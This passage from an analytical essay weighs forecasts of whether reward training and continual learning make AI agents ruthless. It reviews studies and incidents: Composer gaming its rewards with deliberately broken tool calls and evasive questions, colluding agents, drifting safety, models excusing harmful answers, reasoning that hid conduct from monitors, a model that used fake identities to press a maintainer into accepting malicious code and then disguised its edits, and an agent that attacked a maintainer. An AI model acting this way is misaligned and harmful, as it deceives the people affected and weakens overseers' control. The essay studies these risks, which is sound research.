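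| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of good and bad tool use | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, given reward training for tool use | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two models with extra training started ahead of the ordinary Qwen3-4B and finished behind it. Skipping the tool was usually sensible on the easy problems, but the agents wrongly kept skipping it on the hard ones, which is a fault of judgement more than of values. Still, only a handful of experiences in the prompt overrode a habit that developers had trained into the weights. A battery agent that had skipped safety checks on a few easy batches could make the same mistake.

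The scaffold can change an agent's conduct too. Shao and colleagues had a program spend 20 rounds improving the workflow around Qwen2.5-72B so that it would write better code. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The final workflow looked harmless: it had the model write three answers and then combined or chose among them, which tended to favour the most detailed. If the model refuses each time with a probability of 36.3 percent, and the three attempts are independent, it refuses all three in

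0.363³ = 4.8 percent

of cases, which is close to what the researchers measured. So the model may have been no more willing to help with harmful requests than before. The workflow gave it three chances to comply and passed over the refusals. A supervisor can read a scaffold like this one line by line and still miss what it does.

### How misconduct spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other's results. Han and colleagues had eight Qwen3-8B agents decide simultaneously whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. The agents played three rounds, and between rounds each saw what the others had done and earned.

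When success required four colluders, 76.8 percent of the ordinary agents colluded. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1 percent with one method and 35.7 percent with another. Over the following rounds, the rate rose again if success required two or four colluders. If it required six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding.

The pay-offs explain much of this. An agent breaks even when collusion has a 50 percent chance of success, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose each agent colludes 35.7 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that enough of the other seven join in is about 95 percent when collusion needs two agents in total, 48 percent when it needs four, and 6 percent when it needs six. When it needs four, one successful round is enough to make collusion look profitable.

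The agents' weights stayed fixed, and they were responding to the record of earlier rounds in every prompt, so deleting that record should return them to their original behavior. The misconduct would last if the agents kept the record in permanent memory or if their owner retrained them on the record.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents will share memory, because learning everything separately is inefficient. Coding agents that work on the same project already read a shared file of instructions. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread through such a memory more easily than others. An agent that wants lasting influence has a reason to write notes that will give later copies the same aim, while an agent that cares only about today's test results does not. The "spiral personas" that Adele Lopez has described are a partial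 precedent. These chatbot characters persuaded users to post text that would call up the same character in other conversations. Agents with a shared memory would not need people to spread the text for them. Notes in plain language would be the easiest to copy, though also the easiest to inspect and delete.

### Drift when the weights change

The Absolute Zero system resembles Byrnes's sealed box on a small scale. One model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested versions built on Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion weights, and all of them became less safe after training. The researchers also repeated the training on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer service agent. SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses practice tasks based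 on its recent failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

These models may have lost restraint for reasons other than reward. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar loss in safety-trained models that were trained further, without reward, on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, succeeded about 2 percent of the time before this further training and 20 to 60 percent of the time afterwards, depending on the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats such losses as a structural property of further training, since even harmless data can damage what a model learned about safety.

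So the decline in the self-trained models may have been mostly forgetting. Testing this would require comparing them with models given the same amount of further training without reward. The cause matters because a model that has forgotten how to refuse will help whoever asks, but it has not acquired a plan of its own. Forgetting would still remove some of the restraint that the favourable forecast relies on, leaving less for reward training to override.

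The chemistry experiment also gives the favourable forecast some support. Some of the models were trained on moral commentary alongside troubling text from the start of pretraining. The chemistry material lowered their scores on tests of values, as it did for the other models, but their scores stayed higher. The early commentary did not clearly protect against jailbreaks.

### Learning to please users

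Weight updates can also be based on the reactions of an agent's users. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent this way. A grading model uses each reaction to classify the agent's previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the reaction contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the grading model turns it into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had been given the hint. The agent ran on a version of Qwen3-4B and was updated after every 16 samples. A larger Qwen model simulated the users.

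One of these users was a student who wanted homework done without any sign that an AI had done it. The student asked for revisions whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or boxed results. The researchers considered the agent to have learned this preference once its first reply met the student's wishes in three sessions in a row, before the student had mentioned style. This took 19.2 sessions on average when the agent learned from the student alone. If each session produced four samples, that would be fewer than five updates to the weights.

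The agent learned faster, in 11.6 sessions, when it also served a teaching assistant who marked the homework and a teacher who commented on it. One model then did the homework, graded it and wrote the feedback, and each user's wishes shaped the weights that served all three. A memory system that left the weights unchanged needed 13.4 sessions for the student alone and 13.6 with all three users. When each user had a separate agent, the memory system was faster than weight updates for the student but slower for the teaching assistant (16.0 sessions against 11.8) and the teacher (15.8 against 14.0), and the two methods were about equally fast on average. When one agent served all three, weight updates were clearly faster on average (10.3 sessions against 14.5).

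*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the homework task as arguably a case of an agent learning under poor incentives. Within a few sessions, the agent learned to help a student mislead a teacher. But it did this by learning to write in plain prose, a formatting style with many innocent uses. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the agent adapted to its users. They did not measure whether it also became more willing to conceal other things, which the insecure-code experiments give a reason to check.

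Selection by users can also make an agent better at planning. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), each new version of Qwen3-4B learned from a selection of its predecessor's work. By the fifth generation, its performance had more than doubled in every planning domain tested. The researchers warn that when users make the selection, it acts as a hidden reward that developers can hardly control and that could conflict with safety training.

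### Repeated doses of character training

Two experiments come close to testing small, repeated doses of character training like those in Jackson and colleagues' protocol. In one condition of the chemistry experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry samples, making up 4.8 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in the earlier dilution calculation. Jailbreaks then succeeded only about 2 percent of the time, the same rate as before the chemistry training, and the models recovered most of what they had lost on the tests of values. The forum version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes its results as preliminary, and its models have 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

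In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried training that, unlike chemistry lessons, rewards a model for abandoning its character. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules. Three told it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which the original model lacked, so it was easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems.

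Without the character training, harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 percent by then, and by step 120 the gap had almost closed. In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change, but harmful answers still reached 65 percent by step 120. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the effect did not come from the content of that rule.

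Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution did even less against cheating. The models received reward training in programming environments that could be gamed, then faced tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and the constitution reward did not reduce their cheating.

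The character-trained models kept some of their character on tasks that the reward did not cover. After learning to cheat at programming, they cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. After learning to answer the disguised requests, they lied hardly more than before, whereas the original model's lying increased. A battery agent with this history might tamper with the rig but remain honest with its suppliers.

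Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. In one case, the reason given was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Evidently, an agent can keep the wording of its rules while reward changes which cases it thinks they cover.

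Together, the experiments fit the earlier dilution calculation. Most of what the battery agent learns about electrolytes is as neutral as the chemistry lessons, so a small dose might be enough during that learning. It probably wouldn't be enough on the few occasions when the agent could raise its cycle count by cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues cite mixed evidence from two other studies on how well such training lasts. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the model was further trained with rewards to improve its abilities. In a 2026 study by Baines and colleagues, a small fraction of conflicting data erased the effects of alignment training.

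Repeated short rounds of safety training may work better than their size suggests. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model whose safe behaviour has faded relearns it much faster than it first learned it. Shao and colleagues had less success with a short round of safety training on a self-trained 7-billion-weight model, which raised its safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training. That model was built on a pretrained model that had not yet been made into an assistant, so it may have had little earlier safety training to recover.

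### Why tests before release expire

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a learning agent's output as a draw from the distribution

p(output | z, x)

where x is the input and z is the agent's internal state, including its notes and weights. In a frozen agent, z is always what the testers saw. In the battery agent, z changes with every lesson, and the testers saw only the first value.

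Suppose the company tests its agent in 3,000 situations before release and finds no serious fault. It can then be 95 percent confident that the agent would fail in fewer than about one in 1,000 situations of that kind. Now suppose that each night's learning has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault. Over 300 nights, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26 percent

The January test is still correct about the January agent, but it says little about the one at work in October.

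This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. The Oxford post gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns that giving in makes users happy, and after thousands of conversations it refuses much less often than it did in its tests.

Retesting periodically would help, but the customer service agent passed five checks in a row before failing one. If every user's copy learns separately, testing each copy after each lesson soon becomes impractical. Testers could instead try to reproduce months of memory before release, though the entries in a real memory depend on each other in ways that are hard to fake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that an agent that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Testing a frozen copy and then discarding it would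 avoid that problem. The loss of a fixed model affects training as well as testing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many training methods assume a single base model that does not change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting agents through long simulated careers before release, and training other models to forecast how an agent will change. They acknowledge that this may be as difficult as forecasting other complex systems, where a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different result. One well-rated refund, for example, was enough to change the customer service agent. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* adds that running more simulated careers can never rule out such sensitivity, though a single one can reveal it.

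### How far these runs are from open-ended learning

The agents in these experiments learned for three rounds, 100 rounds or 200 training steps, depending on the experiment, and most ran on models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger model might recognize that a record is misleading, or might find more profitable ways to use it.

A longer run with a better model would still leave most of the gap between these agents and the one imagined in the dispute over open-ended learning. That agent has built up fields of knowledge nobody else understands, and its values have to cover choices no person has described. The agents in these experiments learned nothing their testers did not already know. Absolute Zero set its own tasks, but they were familiar kinds of programming tasks, and the testers could always tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

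The measures are also only loosely related to ruthlessness. Refusing to write malware, using a calculator when a problem is hard and passing a test honestly are all worth tracking, but a ruthless planner could do all three while they served its purpose. To observe ruthlessness, researchers would need agents with goals that take weeks to reach and that people obstruct.

The memory results are the most reassuring because removing the misleading histories eliminated the bad conduct completely. But if Byrnes is right that deep new knowledge has to go into the weights, learning through memory is the kind that matters least to his argument. The results on weights are more relevant, but they can't simply be extrapolated. A decline over 200 steps might level off or continue, and in the collusion game the same agents grew worse or better from round to round depending on how many partners they needed.

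## What deployed agents have done

The agents that companies and programmers use are stronger than most of those in the experiments, and they deal with real people who sometimes get in their way. They also have most parts of the hybrid agent in dispute. A coding agent of late 2026 is built on a pretrained language model, has had a lot of reward training, and plans in its written reasoning. It can keep notes and skill files that carry lessons from one session to the next, but its weights usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

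No company appears to have released a widely used agent that decides for itself what to learn and keeps retraining its weights on the results, though the coding company Cursor comes closest. Deployed agents therefore provide some evidence of how reward training affects a human-like character, but almost none of how years of open-ended learning would affect it.

### Cursor's live updates

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model Composer on live use, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a trial with users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code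 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

Composer also learned to game the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any session in which the model called a tool incorrectly. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making broken calls on purpose, and so avoided a negative reward. Suppose that success earns one point, failure costs one, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The attempt is then worth

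p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, while a discarded session is worth zero. Training did not need to reward the broken calls directly. If it made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, something else had to become more likely, because the probabilities add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Another part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so it could not lose points for code it never wrote. Composer started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A good programmer also asks questions when instructions are unclear, but nothing in this reward made it better to stop asking and write the code. In a single session, the model might have seemed merely careful, but Cursor noticed the change in editing rates and adjusted the reward.

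Tricks like these are consistent with both forecasts. Under the unfavourable one, agents trained on reward will find gaps in any score. Under the favourable one, a decent character will resist serious wrongdoing, but asking too many questions is not serious wrongdoing. The broken calls fit the favourable forecast slightly less well, because a conscientious programmer would not sabotage a task to protect a performance record.

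Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but also makes cheating harder to get away with, since real users notice when their work isn't done. They treat each trick as a bug report. The argument is good where users can judge the result, as they often can with code. But the battery agent's colleagues might take months to discover that a cell was worse than its score indicated.

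Cursor's checks before each release reduce the danger of bad updates, but even a small remaining risk adds up over frequent updates. At one update every five hours, a model would change about 1,750 times a year. If each update had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, as assumed earlier for the battery agent, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 83 percent. The post describes tests for coding regressions but no tests of whether Composer became less honest in general.

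### Coding agents that do the task and stop

In early 2026, Byrnes discussed the good behaviour of coding agents with Liron Shapira, a software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira shares much of Byrnes's pessimism but had recently started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in earnest. He thought it was worth $20,000 a month, though he paid $200. He had once expected that even an AI asked to fetch coffee would optimise everything around it. Claude Code instead worked for a while, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. Shapira said this had changed his mind slightly but significantly about how hard it is to build agents that do what people want.

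Byrnes had not installed a coding agent but believed the reports. The reports did not change his forecast, and when Shapira pressed him for a number, he put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent. He thinks Claude's apparent niceness is no evidence either way about more powerful future systems, because he expects those to run on different algorithms. Shapira compared today's models to aeroplanes and the systems Byrnes fears to rockets. Byrnes liked the analogy and added that expertise in designing aeroplanes does not necessarily help anyone build a better rocket.

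Byrnes again credited imitation for the good behavior of current agents, and gave another reason why reward training might change a model little. A pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining on a text of that length corrects 10,000 predictions. He accepted that reward training could make models somewhat ruthless, especially early ones such as o3, but thought the labs had learned how to limit the damage.

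Both forecasts predicted agents that do the task and stop. The fact that deployed agents behave this way is evidence against an older kind of pessimism, in which any capable agent would pursue even a small errand without limit. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's forecast, but his claim that it is no evidence at all is too strong for hybrid agents. He expects them to lose their restraint gradually as selection by results replaces imitation. If agents stay decent while developers add much more reward training, his forecast should become somewhat less likely.

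Ordinary coding also gives an agent little reason to misbehave. The user wants working code, the agent has learned to produce it, and deception would usually gain the agent nothing. An agent's conduct is better evidence of whether it is restrained or ruthless when it cannot finish the job by permitted means.

### The July 2026 cybersecurity test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, created such a situation by accident in July 2026. It was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that investigators counted,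 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

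One agent also left messages on a public website for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left, so the website served as a shared memory that nobody had given them.

The unfavourable forecast predicted such behaviour. The agent deceived people who stood between it and its goal, though nobody had told it to. AISI attributes the conduct to persistence at a hard task, which errors in the set-up sometimes made harder. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

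Supporters of the favourable forecast could reply that the agent thought it was playing a game. It referred to its targets as "personas", and deceiving a simulated person in a hacking exercise is not ruthless. Human writing about such exercises also describes many tricks that would be crimes elsewhere. If the agent attacked because it believed this was a game, better information about the targets should have stopped it.

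### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

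After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks, while evidence of harm alone, which would have been enough for a decent person, stopped none. The sample is small, and the edited summary contained contradictory statements, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model attacked only because it misunderstood who the target was. The result also resembles Byrnes's description of people who can answer questions about ethics without being motivated by ethics. Another experiment, in which Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chat but badly as an agent, suggests a similar split.

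However, Mythos 5's reasoning does not look like that of a planner with no scruples. It often gave poor arguments that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for Claude that the project's maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so it did not simply lack the ability to reason better. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

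An agent that cared nothing for people would not need to convince itself that they were not real. Some of the character's restraint may have survived, and reward training may have taught the model to reason around it. Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar when their character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply. The model may also have learned the habit because most of its targets in training really were simulated. But Mythos 5 often attacked without considering real-world harm. Across the models tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of runs with attacks.

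These excuses also make an agent harder to supervise. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the written reasoning made the actions look justified.

### Why newer models looked better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often the model next tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

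| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back | Stated that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
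| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it judged that an attack would fail. A more capable model that decided the same way would attack more often. This may partly explain why the score rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent across the three OpenAI models.

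Anthropic's models, by contrast, improved after Mythos 5, with the rate falling from 60 percent to 0.3 percent in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training helped. If training caused the fall, developers can restore a good deal of restraint without giving up capable agents, as the favourable forecast would suggest. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion, and correcting for it takes further experiments.

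A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fake, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano described models that recognise a fake training environment and try tricks there to get a better reward. Tests can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it would be in use.

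In an earlier comparison, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that stronger models did not clearly cheat more. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone makes models ruthless, and it is compatible with Byrnes's view that the training methods are to blame.

### Tests that tempt a model to sabotage its overseers

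An agent planning to escape control would have a reason to interfere with the people and programs that watch it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google tested for this before releasing the model. It did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. They also report that an accidental penalty on written reasoning in one training run led a model to take more shortcuts without mentioning them.

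Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, likewise found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants inside an imagined AI laboratory. Two Claude models often refused to take part in safety work. Open refusal is inconvenient for developers, but one would not expect it from a scheming model, which would do better to accept the work and quietly sabotage it.

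The favourable forecast predicted the absence of sabotage, but the unfavourable one is also compatible with it. A sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, and AISI warns that its method could miss this. The results are still evidence against the more extreme possibility that current agents take every chance to weaken their oversight. Rare attempts to game grading fit both forecasts about equally well.

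### Rare failures among millions of runs

People report striking incidents but not uneventful sessions. If an agent went badly wrong only once in ten million sessions, a hundred million sessions would still produce about ten alarming stories.

Anthropic also tried to count the uneventful runs. After its models broke into real outside systems during other cybersecurity tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found the four incidents the company already knew about, but no others as severe. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Those incidents are therefore weaker evidence of ruthlessness than the replays of the AISI attack.

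Four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the model probably had no way to reach an outsider in most of Anthropic's transcripts, while AISI combined a very hard task with open internet access and no cyber filters.

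Those filters also make the good record of released agents harder to interpret, because that record reflects the combined effect of the model's character, the filters around it and the people who check its work. If a filter blocks an attack, the public record looks the same as if the agent had never tried one.

Outside tests, at least one agent has acted against a person who got in its way. Anthropic describes an agent running on the OpenClaw software that offered a code change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. This fits the unfavourable forecast, in which agents treat people as obstacles, but resentful human programmers write such posts too, and the agent could have learned the idea from them. A planner that cared only about getting its code accepted might have predicted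 that insulting the maintainer would make that less likely.

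## Tests that would separate the two forecasts

Much of what deployed agents have done fits both forecasts, so it does little to decide between them. A result counts as evidence only if the forecasts gave it different probabilities. For someone who starts at even odds,

probability of the favourable forecast = a / (a + b)

where a is the probability that the favourable forecast gave to the result, and b is the probability that the unfavourable one gave to it.

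Suppose the two forecasts start out equally likely, and an agent has an 80 percent chance of behaving well in some test if the favourable one is right and a 30 percent chance if the unfavourable one is right. Good behaviour then raises the probability of the favourable forecast from 50 percent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30), or 73 percent. Bad behaviour lowers it to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.70), or 22 percent. But a misaligned agent, whose goals differ from what its developers want, may notice the test and behave well to pass it. If that increases the 30 percent chance to 70 percent, good behaviour raises the probability of the favourable forecast only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.70), or 53 percent.

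Repeating the test doesn't help much. Suppose a good result has an 80 percent chance under the favourable forecast and a 30 percent chance under the other. Starting from even odds, three independent good results would raise the probability of the favourable forecast to 95 percent. But the results probably wouldn't be independent, because an agent that recognises one staged temptation will probably recognise the next. It is better to vary something whose effect the forecasters dispute: where new knowledge is stored, how much reward training an agent gets, what it read beforehand, or how long it learns on its own.

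### Learning a field from its textbooks

Byrnes's linear-algebra thought experiment needs a model that has never met the field it is asked to extend. Models trained only on old text come close. For a model whose text ends in 1930, information theory would be a good subject, because Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 and mathematicians can check answers about it. Researchers would remove the last chapters from several textbooks and ask the model to derive the missing results under four conditions:

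- without the textbooks
- with the textbooks in its context window and its weights frozen
- the same, but after reward training on learning from books about other unfamiliar fields
- after training its weights on the textbooks

The measure could be what Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, calls gain. Asawa's benchmark runs each agent through a series of related tasks twice, and

gain = score with memory kept − score with memory wiped between tasks

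An agent that scores 60 both times has learned nothing, while one that improves from 20 to 45 has learned a lot, even though its total is lower. This test would compare each textbook condition with the condition without textbooks.

Byrnes and Alex, the reader who disputed his thought experiment, both expect an ordinary pretrained model with frozen weights to fail, so the second condition would hardly separate their forecasts. They disagree about the third condition, where Alex thinks reward training could allow the model to succeed.

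The most useful model for this test is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). For controlled comparisons, the team also released a twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on web text (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*).

Researchers have tried rough versions of two of the conditions, with programming as the new field. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on old text a few Python programs and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. Talkie, one of the models, saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

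ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, instead trained Talkie's weights on 100,000 records of agents doing software engineering. The result solved an average of 20 out of 446 real programming problems, or 4.48 percent. This contrast fits Byrnes's view that new concepts have to go into the weights. However, the weights learned from far more examples than the prompt contained, and copying skilled programmers is not the same as extending a field.

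Talkie has several weaknesses as a test subject. According to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, its context window holds 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. ricdomolm ran the retrained version with a window of 32,768 tokens, but this required changing the weights. Some text from after the cutoff date also got past the filters, and the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, hopes the team will release the training data, which would let others look for leaks.

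Talkie may also fail because it is a weak model. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Talkie's chat version struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, though it was better than other open models at writing passages in a historical context. If the twin cannot answer a question after reading about information theory on the web, Talkie's failure on that question is not evidence about its ability to learn from context. Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level model for summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for one similar to the original ChatGPT.

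Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care than Talkie's makers to keep modern influences out of their model. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text used to train TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. When they taught it to follow instructions, they used only answers whose vocabulary came from the old documents, apart from a short list of function words. Talkie's makers had used a modern Claude model as a judge, and an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists after that training.

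Luo and colleagues check for leaks by measuring how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

Models trained on old text assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff than to earlier ones, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stay fairly flat. Researchers could run the same check on sentences from information theory before giving Talkie a textbook. TypewriterLM's cleaner data came with lower accuracy, as it answered 43.3 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 55.8 percent for Talkie and 77.4 percent for the modern Qwen3-4B.

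A harder version of the test would ask for a theory's founding idea instead of its later developments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack the means to leap to a new explanation in this way. TypewriterLM would be one candidate for the test. *GPT-1905* describes another, whose training text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, has already been trained with rewards for explaining why its physics fails on observations such as the photoelectric effect. A reward like this can itself leak the answer if the grader favours explanations that sound modern.

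The nearest substitute with stronger models is to make them forget something. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three open models to stop recalling each of 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that needed those algorithms. For 9 of the 20, no model reinvented the algorithm in 128 tries without hints. With step-by-step explanations in the prompt, two of the models produced all 20 at least once. For example, Gemma-4-12B never found Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices without help, but succeeded 88 percent of the time with the explanation.

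This shows that a model with frozen weights can use an explanation, as Alex would expect. But the models retained the surrounding mathematics, so the explanation did not have to build one unfamiliar concept on another. Forgetting was also incomplete, so the 11 successes without hints are hard to interpret.

### Increasing the dose of reward training

Developers could train nine copies of one starting model, one for each combination of reward training (1, 10 or 100 units) and character training (0, 5 or 20 percent of the total). They would use the same graders for all nine, including some with known flaws, and then test each copy on temptations that appeared in none of the training.

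If the favourable forecast is right, a modest share of character training should be enough to make misconduct level off as reward training grows. If the unfavourable one is right, misconduct should keep rising, or developers will probably have to keep increasing the share of character training to hold it down.

The main confound is that a longer run contains more flawed tasks if their share stays the same. A bad result could then come from the extra practice at cheating rather than from reward training in general. A second set of runs should therefore hold the number of flawed tasks constant. Researchers would also need to test with chances to cheat that even the weakest version could exploit, because otherwise stronger versions might cheat more only because they are more capable.

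*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests a way to measure how far misconduct spreads. When researchers trained a persona into a model, how often it appeared on familiar tasks often predicted how often it appeared on unfamiliar ones. The relationship was a straight line once they converted each rate into a probit, which is a position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations:

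probit(rate on new tasks) = intercept + slope × probit(rate on familiar tasks)

Probits of −2, −1, 0 and 1 correspond to rates of about 2, 16, 50 and 84 percent. Suppose two models both cheat 2 percent of the time on new tasks, and reward training raises their cheating on familiar tasks from 16 to 84 percent. Cheating on new tasks then rises to 16 percent if the slope is 0.5 and to 50 percent if it is 1. Character training could therefore be reducing cheating even in a model that learned to cheat wherever cheating was rewarded, and the slope would show this.

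The researchers trained with demonstrations, so someone would first have to check that the line also holds under reward training. They found that an unsafe persona spread more when training changed only early layers than when it changed only deeper ones, so all nine runs should update the same layers.

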